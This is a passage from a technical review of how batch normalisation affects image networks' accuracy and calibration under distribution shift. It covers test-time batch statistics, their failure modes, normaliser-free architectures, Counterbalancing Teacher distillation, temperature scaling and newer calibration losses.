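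They then trained a new classifier on the features, using the correct labels. It made fewer errors on features computed with batch statistics than on those computed with stored statistics. Replacing the stored statistics had evidently kept, or even exposed, the information needed to tell the classes apart, but the old classifier's weights no longer suited the features. Fuming You and colleagues settled on a mixture of the two, with 90% stored statistics for classification and 70% for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. A segmentation network trained on images from a computer game improved from 28.4% to 43.9% on street scenes without further training.

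### Real shifts and large training sets

Batch statistics had their clearest success on real data with Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from different hospitals. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared stored and batch statistics on images from a new hospital, for both ordinary and Bayesian networks. They used a signed calibration error, which subtracts confidence from accuracy in each bin and keeps the sign, so negative values mean overconfidence. Batch statistics improved the signed error, closed the accuracy gap between familiar hospitals and the new one, and made results vary less between training runs.

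Seligmann and colleagues concluded that much of this dataset's apparent difficulty comes from stored batch statistics, and they left the dataset out of their main comparison of Bayesian methods. Replacing the statistics at prediction time may work unusually well here. Differences in staining and scanning affect every image from a hospital in a similar way, so one correction per channel can remove much of their effect.

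Gains are smaller or absent when the shift has no such common effect. Schneider and colleagues found no improvement on ImageNetV2. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. It fell more on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other artistic renditions, from 63.8% to 59.9%. Burns and Steinhardt argue that the method mainly corrects changes in texture and style, because most hidden layers of an image network respond to these.

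When Nado and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2, using batch statistics at prediction time reduced calibration error from 0.085 to 0.065 but lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The Brier score, which reflects both, got slightly worse. A user who only needs well-calibrated confidence might accept the lower accuracy, but most users would not.

Large-scale pretraining removes most of the benefit of replacing the stored statistics. Schneider and colleagues found that replacing them reduced mean corruption error from 66.6% to 56.7% in a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet. When the same network was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and in a larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also found that batch statistics worsened accuracy and calibration in a network trained on 300 million additional images. They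 suggest that a dataset this large already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones. If so, the stored statistics and the later layers already suit the corrupted images, and replacing the statistics prevents little extrapolation.

### When the batch misleads

Burns and Steinhardt give a condition under which new statistics undo a shift exactly. The shift must change each channel's activations from x to ax + b, with the same a and b for every image and every position. Dimming that scales every activation in a channel by the same factor would meet this condition. The method can fail when different images or different parts of an image change differently, or when the mixture of images changes but the images themselves do not.

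The simplest failure occurs when a batch contains only one class. If a unit takes the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a batch of cats has a mean of +1, and subtracting it turns every value into 0. The unit's output then no longer distinguishes cats from dogs. Strictly, a change in how often each class occurs isn't covariate shift, but inputs often arrive in runs of the same class even when the overall frequencies are unchanged.

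Burns and Steinhardt work through a milder case. Two equally common classes have feature values centred on −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is at 0. If seven eighths of the batch comes from the negative class, the batch mean is −1.5, and subtracting it moves the centre of the negative class to −0.5. Accuracy falls from 97.7% to 73%.

If the classifier's probabilities are correct under training conditions, its mean confidence with stored statistics stays at 97.7% on the unbalanced batch, equal to its accuracy. Replacing the stored statistics with the batch's mean and variance makes the classifier overconfident, with a mean confidence of about 92%, 19 points above its accuracy.

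On real images, Burns and Steinhardt restricted CIFAR-10-C to fewer and fewer classes. With a single class, accuracy with new statistics fell below 50%. Accuracy remained high when they used new statistics only in the earlier layers and kept the stored ones in the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers. The early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, which differ less between classes, so their averages depend less on which classes are present.

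A black border causes a different failure. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out all but the central quarter of each image's area. The border changes the channel's mean and variance, so correcting for that change distorts the unaltered centre. Replacing the stored statistics with new ones lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet.

Replacing the stored statistics can lower accuracy even on clean test images. Training often uses randomly cropped images with black padding, so the stored statistics include the padding, while test images have none. Recomputing the statistics on test images corrected for this harmless difference as if it were a shift, which lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 92.8%. Computing them on test images with the same random crops restored accuracy to 94.8%. On CIFAR-10-C, the crops raised accuracy from 83.6%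 to 86.7%, but calibration error rose slightly, from 11.3% to 11.7%, so confidence must have increased as well.

### Mixed corruptions

A stream of inputs may contain several corruptions at once, and Taghanaki and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case. They distinguish three scenarios for adapting the statistics:

- adapt-one-test-one, which computes new statistics for each corruption and tests on that corruption
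- adapt-one-test-all, which computes them on one corruption and tests on every corruption
- adapt-all-test-all, which computes them on a random mixture and tests on every corruption

The table gives the error, in per cent, of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images at the middle severity. The new statistics come from batches of 32 images.

| Source of the statistics | Clean images | Impulse noise | Defocus blur | Average over corruptions |
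|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set (stored) | 14.2 | 49.3 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| Matching corruption | 23.8 | 34.8 | 16.8 | 26.1 |
| Impulse noise only | 29.0 | 39.5 | 57.0 | 49.9 |
| Defocus blur only | 20.4 | 59.1 | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Using statistics from the matching corruption reduced the average error by 11 points. Statistics from impulse noise also reduced the error on other kinds of noise but nearly doubled it on blurred images, and statistics from blurred images increased the error on noisy ones. One would expect this if noise and blur change the spread of the activations in opposite directions. With batches of only two images, statistics from either corruption raised the average error to about 62%.

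In the adapt-all-test-all scenario, the adapted network did much worse at every batch size than the network Taghanaki and colleagues trained with an unnormalised teacher. As a control, Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, and replacing the stored statistics then barely changed the error (from 61.1% to 60.9%). A mixture has one mean and one variance per channel, and these may not suit any of the corruptions in it.

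The results on calibration are less discouraging. When Nado and colleagues mixed up to 19 types of corruption in batches of 500, the benefit of using batch statistics shrank, but the networks were still better calibrated than with stored ones. Taghanaki and colleagues measured only accuracy in their three scenarios, so their results don't contradict this.

Recent papers mostly try to make adaptation work on such streams. According to *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), batch normalisation makes adaptation unstable because of mixed shifts, small batches and unbalanced classes. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) divides the incoming data into groups and normalises each separately. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), combining batch statistics with averaging over mirrored images gave networks trained on photographs a score of 58.5% with batches of 16 and 59.9% with batches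 of 128. Delivering the images one class at a time substantially changed the batch statistics and the predictions.

Tiny batches also cause problems without batch normalisation. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) corrects the mean and spread of each channel in vision transformers that store numbers at low precision. With a single image, or with images sorted by class, the measured spread of a channel can fall almost to zero. The correction would then stretch the channel's values enormously, so the method limits the stretch. Without this limit, accuracy on single images from ImageNet-C fell from 54.3% to 53.3%. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) avoids the problem by not using batch statistics. It selects and adapts features by their position relative to a fixed ideal point for each class, derived from the trained network.

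### Does confidence stay justified?

New statistics can restore the range of the activations but not the information that the corruption has destroyed. Suppose a unit's value is +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier outputs the correct probability under training conditions, so its logit is eight times the unit's value. The table gives accuracy and mean confidence when the noise doubles and when the class signal halves.

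| Condition | Accuracy | Confidence, stored statistics | Confidence, new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Noise doubled | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Signal halved | 84% | 92% | 95% |

Doubling the noise increases the unit's variance from 1.25 to 2, so normalising with the new variance slightly shrinks the logits and reduces the overconfidence. Halving the signal reduces the variance to 0.5. The confidence should then fall, and with stored statistics it does, to 92%, because the values are smaller. Normalising with the new statistics stretches the values and raises the confidence back to 95%.

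In the last row, normalisation causes overconfidence just as the general claim describes, because the reduced variance was a cue to uncertainty and the new statistics removed it. After the correction, the two corrupted conditions are indistinguishable. But the network was already overconfident in both conditions with stored statistics, because its single fixed weight didn't respond enough to the change.

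Replacing the stored statistics can improve a network's accuracy and still leave its confidence far too high. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), researchers took networks that had learned from simulated images to estimate a spacecraft's orientation and tested them on real images under two kinds of lighting, lightbox and sunlamp. They computed new statistics for the last block of layers on half of the unlabelled real images and tested on the other half. The average error in orientation fell by 0.09 radians under the lightbox and 0.16 under the sunlamp, but the networks' intervals contained the true orientation only 24–40% of the time under the lightbox and 11–20% under the sunlamp. Such intervals commonly aim for about 90%.

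The researchers' explanation is that training had set the confidence on simulated images, and correcting the activations doesn't change that. They also warn against assuming that newer statistics are better. When they kept the weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet and recomputed all its statistics on the simulated images, the error rose under every condition, including on the simulated images (from 1.03 to 1.39 radians).

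Replacing the stored statistics with new ones erases evidence of the shift from the activations, but a system can keep some of that evidence by comparing the two sets before discarding either. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between them, averaged over all the layers, and found that it correlated with the error on ImageNet-C both before and after the replacement. Within a single type of corruption, the distance predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 percentage points. Predictions for one corruption based on another in the same category, such as blur, were off by 5 to 15 points. They did not try lowering the network's confidence when the distance was large.

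### Adaptation that also trains the network

Many current methods replace the statistics and also train part of the network on the unlabelled test data. Tent, the best known, uses batch statistics and adjusts the learned scale and offset of each normalisation layer to minimise the entropy of the predictions. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes and zero when it is all on one class. Minimising it therefore makes the predictions more confident, whether or not they are correct.

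Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked calibration while Tent adapted a network to CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The calibration error rose steadily to about three times its starting value because the network became more overconfident. The corruption stayed the same throughout, so the increase came from the training, not from a growing shift. Comparing a method like Tent with an unadapted network therefore can't show that batch statistics alone cause the method's overconfidence.

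Correcting the confidence afterwards is difficult, because a correction fitted to one shift may not suit the next. Nam and colleagues ran a fixed network on 15 types of corruption in sequence. The calibration error was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the gaps between confidence and accuracy were at different levels of confidence. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images left an average calibration error of 21.9% on CIFAR-10-C across several adaptation methods and networks.

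One method estimates confidence from how stable a prediction is. It takes the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer for a given image, adds random noise to both, and repeats the prediction 20 times. The confidence is the share of repetitions that give the original class. A second test disturbs the normalised pattern instead, which holds the content of the image. If the prediction also stays the same under this test, it probably doesn't depend on the content, and the method reduces the confidence.

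The method treats an image's mean and spread as style, which shouldn't affect its class, so it doesn't check whether they are unusual. It treats a prediction as less trustworthy if the prediction changes with them. The average calibration error was 7.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 10.7% on ImageNet-C, against 13.8% and 14.8% for the best alternative. When the type of corruption changed over time, the errors were 7.1% and 8.4%, against 15.4% and 10.9%.

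## Training without batch normalisation, or with an unnormalised teacher

Replacing the stored statistics doesn't change a network's weights. If batch normalisation makes networks learn the wrong features, as the weighted-norm argument suggests, a more thorough remedy is to train without it. Taghanaki and colleagues did this with several convolutional networks, including a wide residual network, training on clean CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation and testing on CIFAR-10-C. The networks without normalisation made fewer errors on corrupted images than versions with batch, layer or instance normalisation, but more on clean images.

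Low-variance features can't explain all of this, because layer normalisation, which doesn't favour them, also did harm. The optimiser may have contributed too. In a related experiment on the same data, Taghanaki and colleagues trained the unnormalised network with Adam and the normalised one with stochastic gradient descent, and they may have done the same here. Other researchers found smaller effects on CIFAR-10-C. Galloway and colleagues found that batch normalisation raised the average error by about 2 points, and Nado and colleagues found that an unnormalised network deteriorated similarly to a normalised one.

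Taghanaki and colleagues also removed batch normalisation from PointNet, which recognises objects from a cloud of points in space. They trained it on clean clouds and tested it on altered ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | With batch normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| Noise | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse points | 60.5 | 72.6 |
| Translation | 79.7 | 79.0 |
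| Missing parts | 81.5 | 76.8 |
| Occlusion | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Rotation | 8.8 | 6.9 |

Removing batch normalisation raised the average across the six altered sets from 57.5% to 58.2%, but with the sparse clouds excluded, it would have fallen by 1.5 points. Evidently, whether removal helps depends on the kind of shift, as with Benz and colleagues' image networks.

On Camelyon17, accuracy at a new hospital was 70.3 ± 6.4% with batch normalisation and 72.0 ± 0.9% without it. If the ± figures are the spread between training runs, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but accuracy varied far less without batch normalisation. This fits Seligmann and colleagues' finding that results on this dataset vary less between runs when the network doesn't use stored statistics.

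### Normaliser-free networks

Simply deleting the batch-normalisation layers usually lowers accuracy on clean data, so researchers have designed networks that don't need them. Without extra regularisation (measures against overfitting), the residual networks in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (2021) had higher training accuracy than batch-normalised ones but lower test accuracy. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) reports that, with that regularisation, they matched batch-normalised networks on ImageNet at a batch size of 1,024, did much better at very small batch sizes, and did worse at 4,096 or more.

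Networks without normalisation need extra regularisation, which complicates any comparison of calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that a stronger penalty on large weights kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked, and that batch normalisation has encouraged researchers to use weaker penalties. Some of the overconfidence of normalised networks could therefore come from the weak penalty, and a normaliser-free network could look better calibrated only because it was regularised more. The penalty may not explain all of the overconfidence, since the paper's six-layer network was worse calibrated with batch normalisation at every training setting tried.

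For transformers, *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation layer with a function that computes no statistics:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Training sets α, γ and β. The function squeezes large values towards 1 or −1, as a normalisation layer tends to do, but it treats each value separately, so it doesn't erase an input's amplitude. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the features 2, 4, 6, 8 become 0.20, 0.38, 0.54, 0.66. The features 20, 40, 60, 80 become 0.96 and three values very close to 1, whereas layer normalisation would give both sets the same output. The function's outputs still reflect the amplitude, but the differences between the large features almost disappear.

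*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for a better function and chose erf(αx + s), which has a similar shape. This function outperformed layer normalisation on tasks from image recognition to DNA modelling, apparently because it generalised better rather than because it fitted the training data more closely.

These papers measure task performance, not calibration. The evidence on calibration without normalisation therefore still comes from a few older comparisons, such as those by Ovadia and colleagues and Nado and colleagues, which conflict. Replacing layer normalisation with DyT would be a cleaner test because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If erasing amplitude causes overconfidence, the DyT version should be less overconfident on inputs with unusual contrast.

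### How Counterbalancing Teacher works

Taghanaki and colleagues wanted the unnormalised network's robustness without its lower accuracy on clean data. Their method has four steps:

1. Copy the network, delete the copy's batch normalisation layers and train it with the usual cross-entropy loss. This copy is the teacher.
2. Freeze the teacher's weights.
3. Train the original network, the student, with its batch normalisation layers in place and an extra term in its loss.
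4. Discard the teacher and use only the student.

The student's loss is

cross-entropy + λ · (1/h) Σᵢ (f_T,i − f_S,i)²

where f_T and f_S are the teacher's and student's representations of the same image, each a list of h hidden values, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. If the teacher's values are 1 and 0 and the student's are 0.5 and 2, the mean squared difference is 2.125. The student can reduce it only by matching the size of the teacher's values as well as their pattern. Training both networks together worked less well than training the teacher first.

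The extra term is computed only on training images, so the student is never trained to match the teacher on shifted ones. Any benefit under shift must come from the features the student learns by imitating the teacher.

### Results on corrupted images

The table gives the average error on corrupted images, in per cent. The baselines with augmentation use only a standard set of image changes, while the students use individual operations from AutoAugment, which has a richer set.

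| Corrupted data and network | Augmentation | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, wide residual network | No | 39.6 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, wide residual network | Yes | 26.9 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, AllConvNet | Yes | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C, wide residual network | Yes | 53.3 | 33.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C, AllConvNet | Yes | 56.4 | 39.8 |

The first row is the cleanest comparison, with a gain of 14 points. Comparing the unaugmented baseline with the augmented student would give an apparent gain of 28 points, but about half of that comes from augmentation.

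In the other rows, part of the gain may come from the richer augmentation. AutoAugment without a teacher reduced the wide residual network's error on CIFAR-10-C to 23.9%. Taghanaki and colleagues also trained the same network with SimCLR, which trains a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly. The SimCLR network's error was 23.1% with the same augmentation operations as the student. The teacher therefore seems to help a good deal, though SimCLR's training differed in other ways.

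In a preliminary test on ImageNet-C without tuning, a ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 80.1% to 76.5%. The error fell from 79% to 62% under reduced contrast but rose from 71% to 81% under frost.

### Other kinds of shift

VLCS combines photographs of five kinds of object from four collections. A model trains on some collections and classifies images from another. The student averaged 77.6%, compared with 75.8% for the best earlier method in the paper's table, and scored highest on three of the four collections. The table doesn't include the same network trained without a teacher. You, Li and Zhao's ordinary network scored 77.2% on VLCS with stored statistics, so the teacher may have contributed little, unless the two tests differ in important ways.

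The PointNet comparison includes both the normalised network and the unnormalised teacher. The student averaged 59.5% on the altered clouds, 2.1 points above the normalised network and 1.3 above the teacher. It scored 78.1% on noise and 68.4% on sparse points, keeping most of the teacher's advantage over the normalised network. On missing parts, where removing normalisation had hurt most, it scored 82.6%, higher than either network.

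Taghanaki and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. When the background came from the wrong class instead of the right one, the baseline's accuracy fell by 14.3 points and the student's by 8.1. The student evidently relied less on the background, but a background isn't necessarily a low-variance feature.

### Would a normalised teacher work as well?

Distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), often improves the student whatever the teacher's architecture. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether training included distillation. Of the training methods they compared, distillation improved calibration the most, even when the teacher was much worse calibrated than the student.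 In one case the students were pruned copies of the teacher, and they still did better.

Although those results come from ordinary ImageNet images, they show that Counterbalancing Teacher needs a control in which the teacher keeps its batch normalisation. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the student's improvement comes from the teacher's lack of batch normalisation and how much from having a teacher at all.

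### The calibration table

Taghanaki and colleagues report large improvements in calibration:

| Measure | Normalised baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.378 | 0.142 |
| Mean absolute calibration error | 0.341 | 0.116 |
| Sharpness (spread of the predicted distribution) | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Continuous ranked probability score (lower is better) | 0.481 | 0.041 |

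The baseline is the batch-normalised network from the coloured-squares experiment, whose accuracy collapses when the squares are removed. Suppose such a network classifies every digit without squares as a "2", with 99% confidence. If half the digits are 2s, its accuracy is 50% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 49 points. A student with the same confidence but 95% accuracy has a gap of 4 points, so it is far better calibrated without being any less confident.

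The ranked probability scores suggest that something like this happened. When a yes-or-no prediction is nearly certain, its score is close to 0 if it's right and close to 1 if it's wrong, so the average score over many such predictions is roughly the error rate. By this estimate, the baseline was wrong nearly half the time and the student about 4% of the time. The calibration errors imply a smaller difference, so these figures don't give the exact accuracies, but the paper confirms that the baseline was less accurate.

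The student's predictions were also more spread out, which may mean it was less confident. If sharpness is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no prediction, the two values correspond to confidences of about 99.98% and 99.6%. Such a small change in confidence couldn't produce the improvement in calibration, so most of the improvement would have to come from accuracy.

A better comparison would report accuracy and mean confidence on CIFAR-10-C for four networks: the normalised baseline, the unnormalised teacher, a student of that teacher and a student of a normalised teacher. Comparing two networks at corruption strengths where they are equally accurate would isolate the difference in confidence.

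Repeating the comparison after temperature scaling would also help, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) did for several families of image network. Some families that overlapped in calibration and accuracy before scaling separated clearly after it. Other differences can disappear after scaling. One network's calibration error on clean images was then about 0.018 whether it had been pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

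### Temperature scaling under shift

Temperature scaling doesn't change the normalisation layers. It divides every logit by the same constant T, fitted on held-out images. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy doesn't change. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, temperature scaling cut the calibration error of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. That result depends on the held-out and test images coming from the same distribution.

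Under shift, the method can't correct predicted standard deviations that grow less than the errors do, which is easiest to see in regression. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) studied networks that replace slow engineering simulations and predict a standard deviation with each value. They trained the networks on fastback cars and tested them on estate cars. For an ensemble of five, the error in predicted air pressure was 1.35 times as large on estates as on fastbacks, but the predicted standard deviation was only 1.11 times as large. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same constant would leave that ratio of 1.11 unchanged.

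Tangsali and colleagues fitted such constants on familiar cases. With this correction, the ensemble's errors on the estates were only about 1.06 times as large as predicted. The correction failed in a test on aircraft wings at angles outside the training range. A Gaussian process, which measures distance from the training data, had errors 4.7 times as large as predicted. Dropout, which repeats each prediction with random units switched off, had errors 2.0 times as large as predicted.

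The same argument applies to logits but not exactly to confidence. If a yes-or-no network gives logits of 4 on familiar images and 3 on shifted ones, its confidences are 98% and 95%. Dividing by a temperature of T = 2 reduces the logits to 2 and 1.5 and the confidences to 88% and 82%. The gap in confidence widens, but the shifted logit is still three quarters of the familiar one. If accuracy is 88% on familiar images and 60% on shifted ones, the network is now well calibrated on familiar images but 22 points overconfident on shifted ones.

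With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which images receive the highest confidence. Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones by confidence. It occasionally increased calibration error, because it minimises cross-entropy rather than calibration error.

### Frequency-aware gradient rectification

A better remedy would lower confidence more on shifted images than on familiar ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attempt this by removing fine detail from a random share of the training images in each pass through the data. They argue that shifts mainly alter fine detail, which networks use as a shortcut. The filter works like strong JPEG compression, on blocks of eight by eight pixels.

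Filtering alone makes the network underconfident on clean images. The method therefore computes two gradients at each step: g_main, from the main loss on all the images, and g_cal, from a calibration loss on the unfiltered ones. If the two conflict (their product g_main · g_cal is negative), it removes the conflicting part:

g = g_main − (g_main · g_cal / ‖g_cal‖²) · g_cal

For example, if g_main is (1, −1) and g_cal is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (1, 0). A small step along it no longer increases the calibration loss.

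The table gives calibration error, in per cent, for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with batch normalisation. The method uses dual focal loss, which weights each example according to the network's confidence, so the table also includes results for that loss alone.

| Shifted data | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, temperature scaling | Dual focal loss | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.5 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 9.0 |
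| CIFAR-100-C | 41.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 25.8 | 36.2 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 12.2 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose by only one point, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower confidence. The network kept its batch normalisation, so such severe overconfidence is avoidable even with it. On the other three datasets, the new loss accounts for most of the gain. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on TinyImageNet-C, probably because the temperature that suited clean images was below 1, which raises confidence on all images.

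In a separate test, filtering alone gave a calibration error of 9.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 11.5% on clean images. Gradient correction alone gave 18.6% and 2.2%, and the two together gave 6.8% and 0.7%. Together they lower confidence where accuracy has fallen and preserve it where accuracy is still high, which a single temperature can't do.

The filter may counteract an effect of batch normalisation, since Wang and colleagues found that a batch-normalised network used fine detail more than one without it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not test unnormalised networks, so this is a guess. On a small vision transformer, which uses layer normalisation, the full method reduced calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 5.5% to 2.8%, but dual focal loss alone reduced it to 2.6%.

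### Expectation consistency loss

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, assume that unlabelled images from the new setting are available during training. They first prove the condition under which covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged: among the inputs that receive a given confidence, the average true probability of being right must be the same before and after the shift, even if the inputs themselves change completely.

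Suppose a network gives 80% confidence to two kinds of input, A and B, and is right on 90% of A and 50% of B. If A is three times as common as B in training, average accuracy is 80% and the network is well calibrated. If B then becomes three times as common as A, average accuracy falls to 60% and the network is overconfident, even though neither kind of input has changed. A network that gave A and B different confidences could avoid this, but no training loss can produce such a network if per-input normalisation has made A and B identical.

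To estimate the true probabilities, Dong and colleagues add a second output to the network and train it on the labelled data. They then group inputs by confidence and add a penalty to the usual loss:

Σⱼ wⱼ · ‖average for training inputs in group j − average for new inputs in group j‖

Each average is taken over the second output's probabilities, and wⱼ is the share of new inputs in the group. This pushes the network to give the same confidence to inputs it is equally likely to get right, whichever setting they come from.

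In the hardest test, networks trained on two collections of handwritten digits had to classify photographs of house numbers. The first three numeric columns show calibration error in per cent, and the last shows the change in accuracy due to the new loss, in percentage points.

| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Expectation consistency loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
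| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 21.5 | +1.7 |
| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 36.8 | +2.1 |
| DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 38.4 | −1.2 |

Temperature scaling barely helped. The new loss cut calibration error by 31 to 42 points with little change in accuracy, so the improvement must come from lower confidence. The remaining errors are very large. LeNet-5's calibration error was 21.5% without labels from the house numbers and 1.0% when it was calibrated with them.

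The error probably remains partly because the second output learns its probabilities from the handwritten digits. It shares the network's hidden layers, so if those layers represent a house number much like a familiar digit, the second output will probably be overconfident about it too.
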